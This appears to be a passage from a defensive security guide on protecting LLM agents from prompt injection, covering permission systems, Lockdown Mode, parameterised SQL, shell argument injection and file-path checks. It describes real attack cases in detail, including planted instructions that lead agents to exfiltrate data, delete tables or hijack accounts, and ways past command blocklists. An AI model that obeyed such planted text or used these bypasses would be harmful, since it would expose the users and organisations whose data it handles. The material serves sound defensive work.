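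Fixing the arguments of tool calls in advance, as well as the tools, removes some of the remaining risk. Willison's trifecta newsletter describes this "plan-then-execute" pattern from a 2025 paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues. If a user asks the agent to send today's schedule to their boss, the agent plans one call to read the calendar and another to email the boss's address. A planted calendar entry can corrupt the message, but it can't change the recipient. Information-flow systems such as CaMeL go further by tracking which data came from untrusted sources.

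*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) deals with tasks that nobody can plan in advance. It describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools, checks each call against a list of rules and blocks calls that match none. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the work proceeds. Ordinary code then checks whether each change would allow any call that the old rules blocked. Changes that would do so need approval, and changes that only tighten the rules take effect at once.

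In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the jobs in a particular email:

1. The first rules allow only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes rules for reading mail and using Slack, which need approval because they add permissions.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and a tighter rule restricts messages to that recipient. This takes effect automatically.
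4. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows sending email, so Progent blocks the call. If the planted text deceives the model into proposing such a rule, the approver can refuse it.

On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents remained as useful as before on both. Only 6% of the rule changes on AgentDojo needed approval, so a person could plausibly read all of those.

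Progent guarantees that permissions never grow without approval, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the approver. One setting approves every expansion automatically, which makes the guarantee worthless. Even a careful approver has to tell a genuine list of jobs from a forged one. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent checks only tool calls. It would not stop the planted image in the support assistant's summary, because the model writes that image into its answer without calling a tool. Mistakes in handwritten rules would also leave gaps.

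### What users give up in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI went further than most vendors in removing features when it launched Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, in February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes it as intended for a small group, such as executives and security teams, and unnecessary for most users. OpenAI first offered it only to organisations, then extended it to personal accounts in June. The setting limits network requests that could carry data to an attacker and turns some features off completely where OpenAI cannot give a firm guarantee. Users lose considerable functionality, as listed in OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* and the announcement.

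| Feature | What the user loses |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Live pages; ChatGPT reads only stored copies, which may be old or missing |
| Images | Images from the web, and possibly any images in ordinary answers; uploading and generating images still work |
| Deep research, including shopping research | The whole feature |
| Agent mode | The whole feature |
| Canvas, an editor for text and code | The option to let generated code use the network |
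| File downloads | Files that ChatGPT would fetch for analysis; uploaded files still work |
| Connected apps on personal and small business accounts | Live access and write actions that conflict with the protections, as well as the finance and shopping-agent features |

Stored pages make browsing safer because ChatGPT can read them without sending a request outside OpenAI's network. They can still contain planted instructions, so an attacker may be able to make ChatGPT give a wrong answer.

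The mode also leaves some ways for data to get out. It doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In organisation-managed workspaces, it doesn't switch off every connected app, and administrators have to choose which ones to allow. OpenAI advises them not to allow untrusted apps or any write action whose result an outsider might see. It rates reading from a trusted app as a medium risk, because the app can supply the data an attacker wants to steal.

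Willison (2026) approves of the mode because its restrictions don't depend on a model's judgement. He also infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, acknowledged the loss of functionality but considered it worthwhile for people at elevated risk.

### How Rovo leaked data with web search switched off

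Rovo is Atlassian's AI assistant for products such as Jira, which tracks tasks and support tickets, and Confluence, which stores a company's documents. Administrators can switch off Rovo's web search for a whole organisation. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* reports that Rovo could still send data to an attacker's website with web search off.

In the security firm's demonstration, a user uploaded a document with a hidden instruction and asked Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Without asking for approval, Rovo added the contents of tickets and documents to a web address belonging to the attacker and opened it. The attacker's server recorded the request. When the user returned to the chat, it showed only the suggested ticket updates.

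Rovo used one tool to search the web and another to open the results. The setting that switched off web search removed only the first. The second still accepted any address, including one the model had just composed, so an attacker who supplied an address did not need the search tool. An administrator would reasonably have assumed that the setting closed the external channel. Rovo also displayed markdown images, so even with both tools removed, data could still have leaked through the user's browser.

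PromptArmor reported the vulnerability to Atlassian on 23 May. Atlassian thanked the firm and assigned a case number, but sent nothing further despite more than two months of follow-ups. Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published.

Anthropic designed the equivalent tool in its Claude chat more cautiously. Claude may open an address only if the user typed it or a search returned it, which blocks addresses that the model composes. The tool could originally also follow links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026 Willison described how the researcher Ayush Paul had used a chain of such links to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic fixed this by no longer letting the tool follow those links.

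A second Rovo flaw shows how customers can limit data leaks when they can't remove a tool themselves. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*, reports that the security firm Varonis used a crafted link to put instructions into a user's chat, and Rovo's research agent then sent company data to the public web. Atlassian fixed the flaw, but its customers cannot fully uninstall Rovo. Varonis advised them to disable browsing agents they don't rely on, disconnect unused integrations, and keep legal, personnel and financial material where Rovo can't access it.

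### A smaller support assistant

Suppose the shop compares three months of logs with the assistant's tools and finds the following.

| Tool | What the logs show | Change |
|---|---|---|
| "Delete message", which came with the mail plugin | No calls | Delete the tool |
| "Read mail" | Daily use, through an account that can also send and delete | Read-only access |
| "Open web page" | Almost only parcel-tracking pages | Replace with "track parcel", which takes an order number |
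| "Send email" | Almost only replies to the customer whose case is open | Replace with "reply to this customer"; staff approve each reply |
| "Look up order" | Daily use, through a shared account that can also change orders | Staff member's own login, read-only, limited to the open case's customer |

The reply tool still needs care, because the customer may be the attacker. If the model has read all the morning's mail, a reply to one customer could contain another customer's address, and the code would send it. The shop can prevent this by separating two kinds of session. A summary session reads everyone's mail but has no tools for looking up orders or replying. A case session starts with an empty context, sees one customer's mail and orders, and can reply only to that customer. A dishonest customer could then extract only the data the shop holds about them. An impostor who forges a customer's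 sender address gets nothing, because the reply goes to the address on file.

The case session still has all three of Meta's properties, so the rule requires the approval in the table. The summary session nominally has only two, but it also has the third until the shop stops the chat from loading outside images, because an image planted in a summary needs only the staff member's browser to load.

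Staff lose some convenience, because they have to write to suppliers themselves and the assistant can no longer open a customer's link to a photograph of a broken vase.

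## Replacing free-form SQL with fixed queries and bound values

The smaller support assistant still has its "look up order" tool, so text the model writes reaches the order database. What an attacker can do with that text depends mainly on whether the model supplies a single value, such as an order number, or writes the whole query.

### What the database does with a parameterised query

PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, accepts commands in two ways. With a simple query, the application sends one piece of text, and the database parses it and runs it at once. A parameterised query takes three steps, which PostgreSQL's *Overview* describes:

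1. **Parse.** The application sends the command with placeholders, such as $1, where the values will go. The database works out the command's structure: which table to read, which columns to return and what to compare. The result is called a prepared statement.
2. **Bind.** The application sends the values separately, and the database assigns each one to its placeholder.
3. **Execute.** The database runs the statement. The application can ask for a limited number of rows.

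The database finishes parsing the query before it receives the value. If the value contains quotation marks or SQL keywords, the database treats them as part of the order number and finds no matching order. PostgreSQL's *PREPARE* explains that the database chooses its plan for finding the rows only after it has the values, but this affects the query's speed and not its meaning.

In the first version of the shop's tool, Python joins the model's text to the command before sending it:

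```python
def look_up_order(order_number):
    return db.query(
        "SELECT status, delivery_date FROM orders "
        "WHERE order_number = '" + order_number + "'"
    )
```

A quotation mark in the order number would end the value early, and the database would treat whatever followed as part of the command. The second version binds the value:

```python
def look_up_order(order_number):
    return db.query(
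        "SELECT status, delivery_date FROM orders "
        "WHERE order_number = $1",
        [order_number]
    )
```

Some libraries use a question mark or %s as the placeholder. A reviewer should check that the code passes the values in a separate argument, because Python's other ways of inserting values into text are as unsafe as joining strings with plus signs.

The database driver, the library that talks to the database, also needs checking. *[BEE-2012] SQL Injection and Prepared Statements* warns that some drivers only imitate binding. They escape the values, insert them into the command and send the combined text to the server. This is less safe than sending the command and values separately, because it relies on the driver escaping every character correctly. PHP's PDO library has a setting that turns the imitation off.

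### When binding does nothing

Binding prevents SQL injection in this tool because the developer wrote the command. If the shop instead had a "run query" tool that took a complete SQL query from the model, the developer could send that query as a prepared statement, and could even ask the model to list its values separately. But an attacker who had steered the model would still control the command itself, so they would not need to inject SQL through a value.

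Parameterised queries, the SQL injection fix for which the NCSC found no equivalent in prompt injection, protect the database only if the model supplies nothing but values. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) observes that a traditional application would never run SQL of its users' choosing, since that is SQL injection by definition, but that businesses often want more open-ended tools for their agents. A team can therefore use prepared statements for every database call and still be exposed, because a tool may let the model write the SQL itself. The quickest way to find out is to read the tools' arguments and look closely at any named "query" or "sql".

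### Table names, column names and sort order

A placeholder can stand for a value but not for a table, a column or a sort direction, because the database needs those to parse the command. If staff want to sort a customer's orders by date or price, the developer has to build part of the command from the model's choice.

OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* recommends mapping the choice to a fixed list, and turning a sort direction into a yes-or-no value that selects one of two keywords:

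```python
SORT_COLUMNS = {"date": "ordered_at", "price": "total_price"}

column = SORT_COLUMNS[sort_by]    # any other word causes an error
direction = "DESC" if descending else "ASC"
```

The program then inserts its own text, either "ordered_at" or "total_price", and the model's word only selects which one. OWASP considers letting users choose the table a sign of poor design, and suggests rewriting such code if there is time.

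Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, which gives agents database tools, has a similar feature called "template parameters", which insert table and column names into a command before the database parses it. Google's *Tools* warns that these parameters are prone to SQL injection and advises developers to list the allowed values. The Toolbox can instead put quotation marks around the name. This keeps the name from turning into a command, but it is weaker than a list of allowed values because the model can still name any table that the account can read.

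### Taking the customer's identity from the session

The second version of "look up order" is free of SQL injection but, like the public chatbot in the LLM2X study, it never checks whose order it returns. The missing part is a second condition, whose value never passes through the model:

```python
def look_up_order(session, order_number):
    return db.query(
        "SELECT status, delivery_date FROM orders "
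        "WHERE order_number = $1 AND customer_id = $2",
        [order_number, session.open_case.customer_id]
    )
```

The model supplies only the order number. The application fills in the customer from the open case, so a request for someone else's order returns nothing. Staff must open the case by hand, because a model that could open cases could also choose the customer.

Google's Toolbox has a ready-made version of this called authenticated parameters, which it fills from the user's login token and does not accept from the model. That suits an application where customers log in themselves, which they don't do with the shop's assistant.

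Binding also doesn't escape the wildcards in SQL's LIKE pattern search. A percent sign matches any text, so a "search my orders" tool without the customer condition could return the whole table to someone who searches for "%".

### Designs from strictest to loosest

The strictest design gives the model a few fixed queries. In Google's example, the developer writes a flight search into a configuration file as a SELECT command, which reads data. The command has placeholders for the airline and flight number, and it returns at most ten rows. The model uses a description to decide when to use the tool. According to Google's *postgres-sql*, the Toolbox runs the command as a prepared statement.

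The Toolbox also includes a tool that runs any SQL. Google generally considers it safe only while a developer is supervising, and calls arbitrary queries from a model "highly dangerous" in production. Yet Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* lists a tool for the company's hosted databases that accepts whole SQL commands, several at a time. The vendor's name therefore doesn't indicate how strict a connector is.

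A looser design lets the model fill in a form, from which ordinary code builds the SQL. For a question about late parcels, the form might hold the measure "late parcels", the grouping "courier" and two dates. The code checks each entry against a list, binds the dates and adds any condition on whose data the user may see. Starburst's *Parameterized query tools usage examples* shows a tool of this kind for analysing customers, with fixed tables, a list of permitted market segments and checks on column names. The form allows many more questions than fixed queries do, and some combinations may reveal more than the developer intended, such as a count of returns by postcode and product that may describe a single household.

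In the loosest design, the model writes the SQL and several controls confine it. None of them is enough by itself.

| Design or control | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed queries | Every command the developer did not write | Other people's rows, if the model supplies the identity |
| Form compiled to SQL | Unlisted tables, columns and functions | Revealing combinations of permitted fields |
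| Generated SQL with a syntax-tree check | Commands and functions outside the allow-list | Whatever the list's author overlooked |
| Restricted views | Reading hidden columns and rows | Misuse of the data that remain visible |
| Row-level security | Reading other customers' rows | Accounts exempt from the policy |
| Read-only role | Direct changes to the data | All reading, and functions that write |
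| Limits on time and rows | Queries that block the database; bulk copying in one go | Small thefts, repeated |

In a syntax-tree check, the application parses the model's query into a tree of its grammatical parts and checks each part by type. It is easy to check too little. The framework Langroid let its SQL agent run only SELECT commands by default, but a SELECT can call functions, and some PostgreSQL functions read files on the server, according to an entry in the vulnerability database OSV. A later advisory, carried by OffSeq, reports that a pattern meant to block one such function missed three other ways of writing the same call. An allow-list of functions would not have had this gap.

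The damage also depended on the agent's database role, the account whose permissions apply to its queries, because only a highly privileged role can read server files. After a similar problem in the connector Postgres MCP Pro, Forkast advised operators to use a role without those privileges and not to treat the connector's restricted mode as a security boundary.

A view is a stored query that behaves like a table. The shop could create one with order dates, couriers and delivery times but no names or addresses, and let the assistant's database role read the view but not the underlying table. OWASP recommends this when an account needs only part of a table.

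A **row-level security** policy adds a condition to every query on a table, whoever wrote the query. Google's *The Private Vault* builds a personnel assistant this way. The application records who has logged in, and the database returns only the rows that person may see. In PostgreSQL, however, superusers and roles with the BYPASSRLS attribute always bypass these policies, and so does a table's owner unless the owner chooses to be bound by them.

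Connection pools, which let many users share a few database connections, complicate row-level security. Bytebase's *Common Postgres Row-Level-Security footguns* points out that the shared connections all log in as the same role, so a policy based on the role can't tell users apart. The application instead stores the user's identity in a session variable, which the policy reads. But a model that writes its own SQL may be able to change that variable and read another customer's rows. Bytebase recommends that only trusted server code set the variable, so the syntax-tree check on generated SQL has to refuse commands and functions that change settings.

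A read-only PostgreSQL role may still change data by calling a function that writes with its owner's privileges. The developer should remove the role's permission to call such functions.

A time limit stops a query that would occupy the database for an hour, and a row limit slows down copying of the data. Both limits should come from outside the query. PostgreSQL's time limit is a session setting that a query can change, so the application should also cancel slow queries itself. The application can set the row limit in the execute step, separately from the SQL command. It should also cap the size of the reply, because a query can pack thousands of records into one row.

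### The P2SQL experiments of 2023

The LLM2X study took its SQL case from a paper by Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2025). They ran their experiments in 2023 and called the attack P2SQL, for prompt-to-SQL. Their chatbots used LangChain, a library that had the model turn a question into SQL, ran the query and passed the result back to the model for an answer.

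Seven attacks were each tried 30 times on a GPT-3.5 chatbot for a job-advert website. One version of the chatbot ran a single query per question, and the other, an agent, could run several. Six of the attacks worked every time on each version that could support them. The seventh, a planted advert that changed the chatbot's answers, worked every time on the simpler version and in 60% of attempts on the agent.

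The most elaborate attack also began with a planted advert. When another user asked about jobs, the agent changed a victim's email address to the attacker's, which would let the attacker take over the account. It then answered the question as usual, without mentioning the advert.

Pedro and colleagues repeated the attacks on six more models. GPT-4 resisted best, and the email attack failed on it, but it still deleted tables and disclosed other users' data despite rules against both in its prompt. Two of the open models, Guanaco and Tulu, were too unreliable to run the agent.

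The researchers then tested four defences on an online bookshop with 212,404 books and about two million reviews:

- A restricted role let the chatbot read tables but not change them.
- Query rewriting replaced each mention of a sensitive table with a smaller query that returned only the current user's rows.
- Preloading put the user's own records into the prompt, so that the model had no need to query them.
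- A guard, which was a second model, searched query results for planted instructions before the chatbot's model received them.

| Attack | Defences that stopped it |
|---|---|
| Delete tables, no rules in the prompt | Restricted role |
| Change records, no rules in the prompt | Restricted role |
| Copy a table, no rules in the prompt | Query rewriting; preloading |
| Delete tables despite a rule | Restricted role |
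| Read another user's data despite a rule | Query rewriting; preloading |
| Change other users' answers through a planted record | Guard |
| Change a victim's email address through a planted record | Restricted role; guard |

The restricted role added almost no delay, while preloading took 0.7 milliseconds and rewriting the query took 1.87. The guard, which relied on a model, added about 0.4 seconds to answers that otherwise took 1.6 to 5.2 seconds. That is roughly 200 times as long as rewriting the query, and the researchers acknowledge that an attacker could deceive the guard too.

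Nobody redesigned the attacks to get past the defences, so the table shows only that each defence stopped a known attack. The models are also obsolete, and the LLM2X study could not reproduce similar attacks on newer ones. The result for the restricted role is less dated, because the database rejects a forbidden command regardless of which model wrote it.

Pedro and colleagues did not test fixed queries, but read-only ones that took the user's identity from the session would have ruled out six of the seven attacks by design. The exception is the planted record that changes other users' answers. The chatbot found that record through an ordinary query it was supposed to run, so no restriction on SQL would have helped.

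### Three database connectors that failed

Anthropic published reference MCP servers for SQLite and PostgreSQL as examples for developers to learn from. Both servers had flaws and spread more widely than examples usually do.

Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* reports that Anthropic's SQLite MCP server put unchecked input into SQL commands. People had copied the code more than 5,000 times before Anthropic archived it in May 2025. When Trend Micro reported the flaw that June, Anthropic replied that an archived demonstration was out of scope, and it planned no patch.

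Trend Micro illustrates the danger with a support desk. A customer's ticket contains SQL that creates a second ticket and marks it "open". The desk screens pending tickets for planted instructions but not open ones, so an agent later reads the second ticket, follows its instructions and emails customer data to the attacker.

The firm's suggested quick patch accepts values separately and binds them, and it rejects any query that contains a semicolon. It still takes the query text from the tool call, so a steered model could send a single command that reads every customer's record, although it could no longer chain commands. A more thorough fix for the support desk would be an "add ticket" tool with a fixed command, in which the customer's text is a bound value and the code sets the status to "pending". The planted instruction would still enter the database, but the desk would screen it.

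**PostgreSQL.** This server was meant to let the agent run any query that only read data. It ran each query inside a read-only transaction, a group of commands in which PostgreSQL blocks writes. Datadog Security Labs found that a query could end the transaction and then delete every table. This was possible because the server sent the agent's text as a simple query, which can contain several commands separated by semicolons.

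The fix sends the SQL text as a prepared statement. PostgreSQL's *Message Flow* specifies that the parse step accepts only one command, so no other command can follow the one that ends the transaction. The prepared statement has no values to bind here, so its protection comes from the one-command limit. The patched server also destroys the database session after every call.

Datadog Security Labs still recommends a restricted role, but shows why it would not have been enough. The unpatched server reused its connections, and any role could change their settings. An attacker could have cut the query time limit to one millisecond, and other users' queries on that connection would have failed until the server replaced the connection.

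A researcher first reported the flaw in November 2024, eight days after the server's release. Datadog sent a patch in April 2025, and Zed Industries applied it to its own version the day it received it. Anthropic corrected its source code on 29 May and archived the project the same day, but did not update the package that people install, which still had about 21,000 downloads a week in August. A team that uses a connector should therefore check which version it has installed, because the installed package may lack a fix already made in the source code.

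The third case, an attack through Supabase's MCP server, used only valid SQL. Supabase hosts PostgreSQL databases, and the server lets coding agents query them. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes a demonstration by the firm General Analysis in which a developer asked the agent to list recent support tickets. One ticket contained instructions to read a private table of access tokens and post its contents as a new message on the ticket, where the attacker could read them. The database had row-level security, but the agent connected through a role that bypassed it.

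Binding values would have made no difference in this attack, because the agent wrote valid queries that its role allowed. Willison notes that the server's read-only mode blocks the database write that the attacker used to get the data out. In that mode, the agent could still have read the tokens and leaked them through another sink, such as a browser that loads images.

Supabase replied in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that no customer had reported a leak. It had already wrapped query results in warnings to the model and experimented with classifiers that looked for dangerous content. It conceded that these measures reduced the risk but did not remove it, and told developers never to connect agents directly to production data (the live records of real customers).

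Supabase's current documentation is less absolute. It permits a production connection when the task requires one, but only to a single project, in read-only mode and with as few tools as possible. Read-only mode runs every query as a read-only database user. Outside that mode, the server can prompt for confirmation before destructive commands, but Supabase warns that it may miss some and that certain programs answer the prompts automatically. Supabase also tells developers not to offer the server to their own customers, because the server acts with the developer's permissions.

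Later connectors have repeated the SQLite mistake. Akamai reports that the database company StarTree responded to a SQL injection flaw in its MCP server by adding an optional login. The login limits who can reach the flaw, but a planted instruction acts through a user who has already logged in.

### What the shop gives up

Fixed queries are less flexible than free-form SQL, and the shop can use a log of past questions to measure how much flexibility it loses. In the example below, which uses invented figures, the support assistant could once write any SQL, and the shop sorts the last 1,000 questions staff asked it.

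| Kind of question | Number | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Status of an order in the open case | 520 | Fixed query |
| The customer's earlier orders | 190 | Fixed query |
| Returns and refunds for the customer | 130 | Fixed query |
| Whether a product is in stock | 60 | Fixed query |
| Totals, such as late parcels by courier | 55 | Form compiled to SQL, on a view without names |
| Searches across customers, such as a half-remembered name | 30 | Staff use the shop's order system |
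| One-off questions | 15 | An analyst writes the query |

Four fixed queries answer 900 of the 1,000 questions, and the first covers more than half. The form handles another 55, leaving 45 the assistant can no longer answer. If each of those takes a person five extra minutes, the shop loses just under four hours.

To keep those 45 in the assistant, the shop would have to maintain the syntax-tree check, the views, the policies, the role and the limits, and a mistake in any of them could expose its customers' data. Thirty of the questions also require searches across customers, which the assistant should not be able to run while it is reading a stranger's email. For this shop, avoiding that work and risk is worth the four hours. It can review the log every few months and write another fixed query when a one-off question starts to recur.

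Four fixed queries would cover very little for a company whose analysts ask something different every time. The company could let the model write SQL, with all the controls in place, against a separate copy of the database that contains no names, addresses or text written by customers. Leaving out the customers' text removes any instructions planted in it, as well as personal details. The copy also has to stay separate from the live system, so that even the worst query can damage only the copy.

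## Passing output to shells, file systems and code

Shells, file systems and programming languages separate commands from values less firmly than PostgreSQL does, or not at all. Suppose the shop now lets staff search a folder of product manuals through the assistant, and lets an analyst ask it for charts of delivery times.

### Starting a program without a shell

A shell reads a line of text and works out which programs to start. It gives some characters a special meaning, so a semicolon, for instance, ends one command and begins another. The manual search uses ripgrep, a text-search program whose command is "rg". The developer could start it in two ways:

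```python
# A shell reads the whole line, including the model's text
subprocess.run("rg " + phrase + " /srv/manuals", shell=True)

# The operating system starts rg and passes on each item unchanged
subprocess.run(["rg", phrase, "/srv/manuals"])
```

In the first version, a semicolon in the phrase could start another program, but in the second version no shell reads the phrase, so ripgrep just searches for the semicolon. The developer gives up shell features such as wildcards and pipes, which feed one program's output into another, and has to write a few more lines of code to replace them.

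Passing arguments to a program as a list protects less than binding values in a database query. PostgreSQL receives bound values separately from the query text, but the search tool ripgrep receives a single list and, by convention, treats any item that begins with a hyphen as an option. A search phrase that begins with a hyphen can therefore change what the program does. This is called argument injection, and it is dangerous because many ordinary programs have options that write files or start other programs.

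*Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes successful attacks on three popular agents. Each agent ran certain commands without asking the user, and each attack needed only one prompt. The firm did not name the agents because their makers were still dealing with the reports.

- The first agent could run software tests written in the Go language. One option of Go's test command names a program to run the tests through, and the researchers named a shell, which was not on the agent's list of permitted commands.
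- The second agent blocked well-known dangerous options and asked the user before creating a file. The researchers found two permitted programs whose options it did not check. One wrote a file and the other ran it.
- The third agent had a separate piece of code for each tool. The code for finding files put the model's search pattern straight into the argument list, and the program read a pattern that looked like an option as an option.

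The third flaw has a simple fix. An item consisting of two hyphens tells most programs that no more options follow, so the shop's search becomes:

```python
subprocess.run(["rg", "-F", "--", phrase, "/srv/manuals"])
```

The "-F" option makes ripgrep look for the exact phrase, so staff lose pattern searches, which few of them will miss.

The other two agents are harder to fix. Trail of Bits explains that blocking every option would make the programs useless, while blocking only the dangerous ones requires a developer to understand hundreds of them. The firm prefers a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. Its second choice is a separate piece of code for each tool that includes the two hyphens. It considers a list of "safe" commands without a sandbox fundamentally flawed.

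The shop could also replace ripgrep with a search written in Python, which would remove the sink. Developers use programs like ripgrep because they are fast and well tested, but searching a few hundred manuals doesn't require much speed. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* (2026) advises developers to avoid command-line tools wherever possible.

### Claude Code's list of read-only commands

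Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, normally asks before it runs a command, but it made an exception for several commands that usually only read data, such as "sort" and "man". Because some of their options do more than read, Claude Code compared each command with a text pattern meant to block those options. *Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways* (RyotaK, 2026) showed how an attacker could still run any command without the user's approval.

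| Number of ways | What the patterns missed |
|---|---|
| 3 | Dangerous options that nobody had thought to block |
| 1 | A shortened option name, which Git accepts in place of the full one |
| 1 | A command inside the editing script that the program sed takes as an ordinary argument |
| 2 | Commands that the pattern divided into arguments differently from the software that ran them |
| 1 | Shell variables that formed a new command when the shell expanded them |

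Passing the command as an argument list would have stopped the last of these, because no shell would have expanded the variables. It would not have stopped a dangerous option passed to `man`. Adding `--`, which marks the end of the options, would not have protected `sed`, because its script is not an option.

Anthropic fixed the vulnerability in version 1.0.93 by replacing the blocklist with an allow-list. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) notes that an attacker needed a way to get text into Claude Code's input, and that users with automatic updates had already received the new version. Developers will probably be interrupted more often, because a harmless option that is missing from the list now needs approval.

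An allow-list can also be too broad. NVD's *CVE-2025-55284 Detail* describes an earlier flaw in Claude Code, fixed in version 1.0.4, in which the list of safe commands let Claude Code read a file and send its contents over the network without confirmation. Reviewers should look up each program on such a list in GTFOBins or LOLBins, two catalogues of legitimate programs that attackers can misuse.

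Some commands cannot be made safe by restricting their options. Coding agents routinely run "pytest", which runs a project's tests, and "npm install", which installs packages. NVIDIA points out that either command can run arbitrary code if an attacker can influence the tests or the packages. Agents therefore need to run these commands in a sandbox.

### Resolving a file path before checking it

Once staff have found a manual, the assistant has to open it. The safest tool takes a product number and has the application look up the file, so the model never supplies a path. Staff then can't open a file that isn't in the catalogue.

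If the tool has to accept a path, the application must work out where the path leads before deciding whether to allow it. Two dots in a path mean "go up one folder", so `/srv/manuals/../payroll` begins with the name of the manuals folder but leads to `/srv/payroll`. A symbolic link is a folder entry that points to a file or folder elsewhere, and a program that opens the link opens that file or folder. A link in the manuals folder could therefore lead to the payroll even if it had an ordinary name such as `kettle.pdf`.

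Resolving a path means following the dots and links to the real location. A check made beforehand tests only the wording of the path. In Python, the right order looks like this:

```python
MANUALS = Path("/srv/manuals").resolve()

def open_manual(name):
    path = (MANUALS / name).resolve(strict=True)
    if not path.is_relative_to(MANUALS):
        raise PermissionError("outside the manuals folder")
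    return path.open("rb")
```

The comparison in the fourth line works on whole folder names. Comparing the text alone would also accept `/srv/manuals-private`, which starts with the same characters. Anthropic's Filesystem MCP server, which lets a model work with files in chosen folders, made this mistake. The security firm Cymulate used it to reach a neighbouring folder, then found a second flaw that exposed the whole disk:

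1. The server resolved a symbolic link, saw that the target was outside the permitted folder and raised an error.
2. The part of the code that caught the error was meant for new files, which have no location to resolve yet. It checked the folder that contained the link instead.
3. That folder passed the check, and the server opened the link.

The server correctly resolved the path before checking it, but then treated a forbidden file as a missing one. An attacker could have used the flaw to write a file that the computer would run at the user's next login. Cymulate reported both flaws on 30 March 2025, and Anthropic released a patch on 1 July. OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) lists 0.6.4 and 2025.7.01 as the first safe versions.

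A tool that creates files needs a separate routine that resolves the parent folder, checks it, accepts only a plain file name and fails if the name is already in use. Someone who can change the folder may still swap in a link after the check but before the file opens. The shop can guard against this by running the tool under an account that can read only the manuals. A link to manuals on a shared drive will stop working, so the developer has to copy those files or add the drive as a second permitted folder.

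The location of a new file also matters. NVIDIA warns that an agent with no command-line tool can still run code by writing to a start-up or configuration file that another program executes later.

### What a schema does and does not restrict

Developers can ask a model for structured output, which consists of named fields in a fixed format. A schema lists each field and its type. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* recommends fixed schemas, required field names and enumerations (lists of permitted values) between an agent's steps, because they remove free-form channels that an attacker could use.

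A text field in a schema can still carry an attacker's data. If the schema requires "tracking_page" to contain text, an attacker's web address satisfies it. Requiring a valid web address doesn't help, because the attacker's address can be valid too. The schema guarantees that the next program can read the output, but that program may still do something harmful with it.

NVIDIA's *Improving Bash Generation in Small Language Models with Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2026) describes a method that blocks any token that would break a shell command's grammar as the model writes it. If the command still fails a syntax check, the model tries again without the grammar constraint. Across 13 small models and 299 tasks, the average success rate rose from 62.5% to 75.2%.

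These figures measure whether commands did the requested job, not whether they were safe. NVIDIA notes that a grammar built from a program's help text may permit hundreds of options, and that a valid command can still be destructive. A developer can write safety rules into the grammar, for example by leaving out dangerous options, but then the protection comes from those rules. The method also broke 181 of the 2,429 attempts that had succeeded without it, and it gave no overall benefit on tasks that needed loops or chained commands.

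*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) divides an agent into two parts. The first reads untrusted text. The second chooses actions and receives only restricted types of data from the first, such as numbers or yes-or-no values, which can inform its choices but cannot contain instructions.

The restricted value can still be wrong. An attacker who controls the first part could change "refund due" from no to yes. The table shows how much choice each type of field leaves an attacker who has steered the support assistant.

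| Field | What the attacker can still choose | What the restriction costs |
|---|---|---|
| Enumeration, such as "refund", "replace" or "ask staff" | The wrong item on the list | A developer has to add each new item |
| Yes or no | The wrong answer | The model has no way to express doubt |
| Number within a range | The wrong number within that range | Staff handle unusual amounts |
| Identifier that the server looks up | Another record the session may use | The model can't refer to anything outside the case |
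| Free text | Any address, command or false statement | Nothing here, but every sink that receives it needs its own protection |

Limiting the range of a number matters for privacy as well as for refunds, because an unlimited number could contain a customer's telephone number. An identifier restricts access only as much as the lookup that uses it. The public chatbot, for example, returned anyone's order.

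Some fields have to be free text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a way to keep that text from the model that has the tools. A second model without tools processes the untrusted text, and ordinary code inserts its result into the tool call. Planted text can still corrupt the body of an email, as it can when the plan is fixed in advance.

### Running model-written code inside the application

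In the designs described so far, the developer can fix at least part of the command. That is not possible when an application runs a whole program written by the model, as some of the frameworks in Liu and colleagues' study did. LangChain, the library used in the P2SQL experiments, once solved maths problems this way. GitLab's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) records that LangChain ran the model's answer with exec, a Python function that runs text as code. The code ran in the application's own process, so it could access everything the application could.

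LangChain fixed this in version 0.0.142, according to the vulnerability database Safety. LangChain's maths feature later used numexpr, a library that evaluates formulas. Wiz's *CVE-2023-39631* explains that numexpr passed its input to eval, a function similar to exec, so an attacker could still run code. CIRCL's *GHSA-f73w-4m7g-ch9x* (2023) lists numexpr 2.8.5 as the fixed version, and LangChain made the library optional.

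An application that needs only arithmetic can parse the model's formula and reject anything except numbers, basic operators and a few named functions. A formula that passes this check cannot open a file or start a program, but the application also cannot solve problems that need several steps of code.

In July 2023, LangChain moved every component with a published vulnerability into a separate package, *langchain_experimental* (LangChain, 2023). Developers now had to install the code deliberately, though the move did not make it safer. One component in the package, PALChain, turned questions into Python code. Before running the code, PALChain parsed it into a syntax tree and rejected import statements and four named functions. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, bypassed this check with a built-in function that imports modules without an import statement.

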